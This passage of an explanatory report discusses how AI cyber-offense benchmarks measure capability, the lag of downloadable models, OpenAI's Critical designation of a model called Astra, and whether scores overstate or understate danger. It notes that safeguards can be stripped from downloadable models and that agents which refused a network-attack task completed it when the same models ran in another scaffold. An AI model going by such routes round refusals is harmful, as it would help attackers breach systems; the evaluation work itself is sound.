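AISI therefore warns against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. It relies more on the direction of change, which is the same in its short tasks, its ranges and METR's data. It also says the trend doesn't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems. A doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean a model can do twice as much damage.

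The same tests can more reliably measure how far one group of models lags behind another. In 2026, AISI compared the best models that anyone can download with those that only their developers can run. The downloadable models performed about as well as the leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. People can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so the lag gives defenders time to prepare. The tests don't need to be fully realistic for this comparison, as long as any lack of realism affects both kinds of model about equally.

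Developers have to make decisions even when the evidence is incomplete. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI based this decision on internal tests and experts' assessments. By the September release, it said that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, which it described as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

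A company can say it can't rule out a capability if tests have failed to show its absence, but saying that a model has the capability requires positive evidence. Among the outside tests, Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closest to this definition. Astra's results there support the claim that it can attack real software by itself, but it solved none of the Elite challenges, and no one was defending the products. No score can settle whether this amounts to "many well-protected systems", which is a matter of judgement.

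OpenAI was still right to act before the question was settled. It responded with stronger protections against misuse, stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full activity and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. An overly cautious designation would cause some delay and inconvenience, but if OpenAI had wrongly decided that the model was safe, attackers might have been using it before anyone noticed the mistake.

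### Two readings of a high score

High scores may exaggerate the danger. Most tests guarantee that the target has a flaw, many tell the agent where to look, and few penalize it for being detected. The first two kinds of help can matter a lot. In RangeBench, removing the list of flaws and the map cut the best model's success rate by almost three quarters. Good defenders would presumably lower it further.

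The reply is that attackers can choose their targets, so an agent that fails against most organisations can still do a lot of harm. It would tend to break into those with default passwords and alerts that nobody reads, and an undefended range is a more realistic test for them. This reply is weaker for a specific, well-defended target, such as a power company, because the attacker can't move on to an easier one.

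Scores could instead understate the danger because testers give agents too little time and money or a poor scaffold. AISI's time horizons, for example, come from runs with a simple scaffold and a small token limit. On the university network, replacing CyAgent with ARTEMIS nearly tripled GPT-5's score. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, found nothing because they refused the task, but the same underlying models did it when run in ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues point out that leading models scored around 50% or less on several security benchmarks when Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting successful misuse by real attackers.

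When real attackers succeed with AI, people may have chosen the targets and corrected the AI's mistakes, so these successes do not show that the benchmarks underestimated the models. Better scaffolds don't help everywhere. The ARTEMIS scaffold, for example, gave GPT-5 no clear advantage on Cybench. A larger budget can also make an agent easier to detect.

Testers can find which error is larger for a given kind of target by changing one condition at a time. They could run an agent on the same network with a small and a large budget, and with and without defenders. They could count an attack as stopped only if the network's normal services kept working. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders but warn that these are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.
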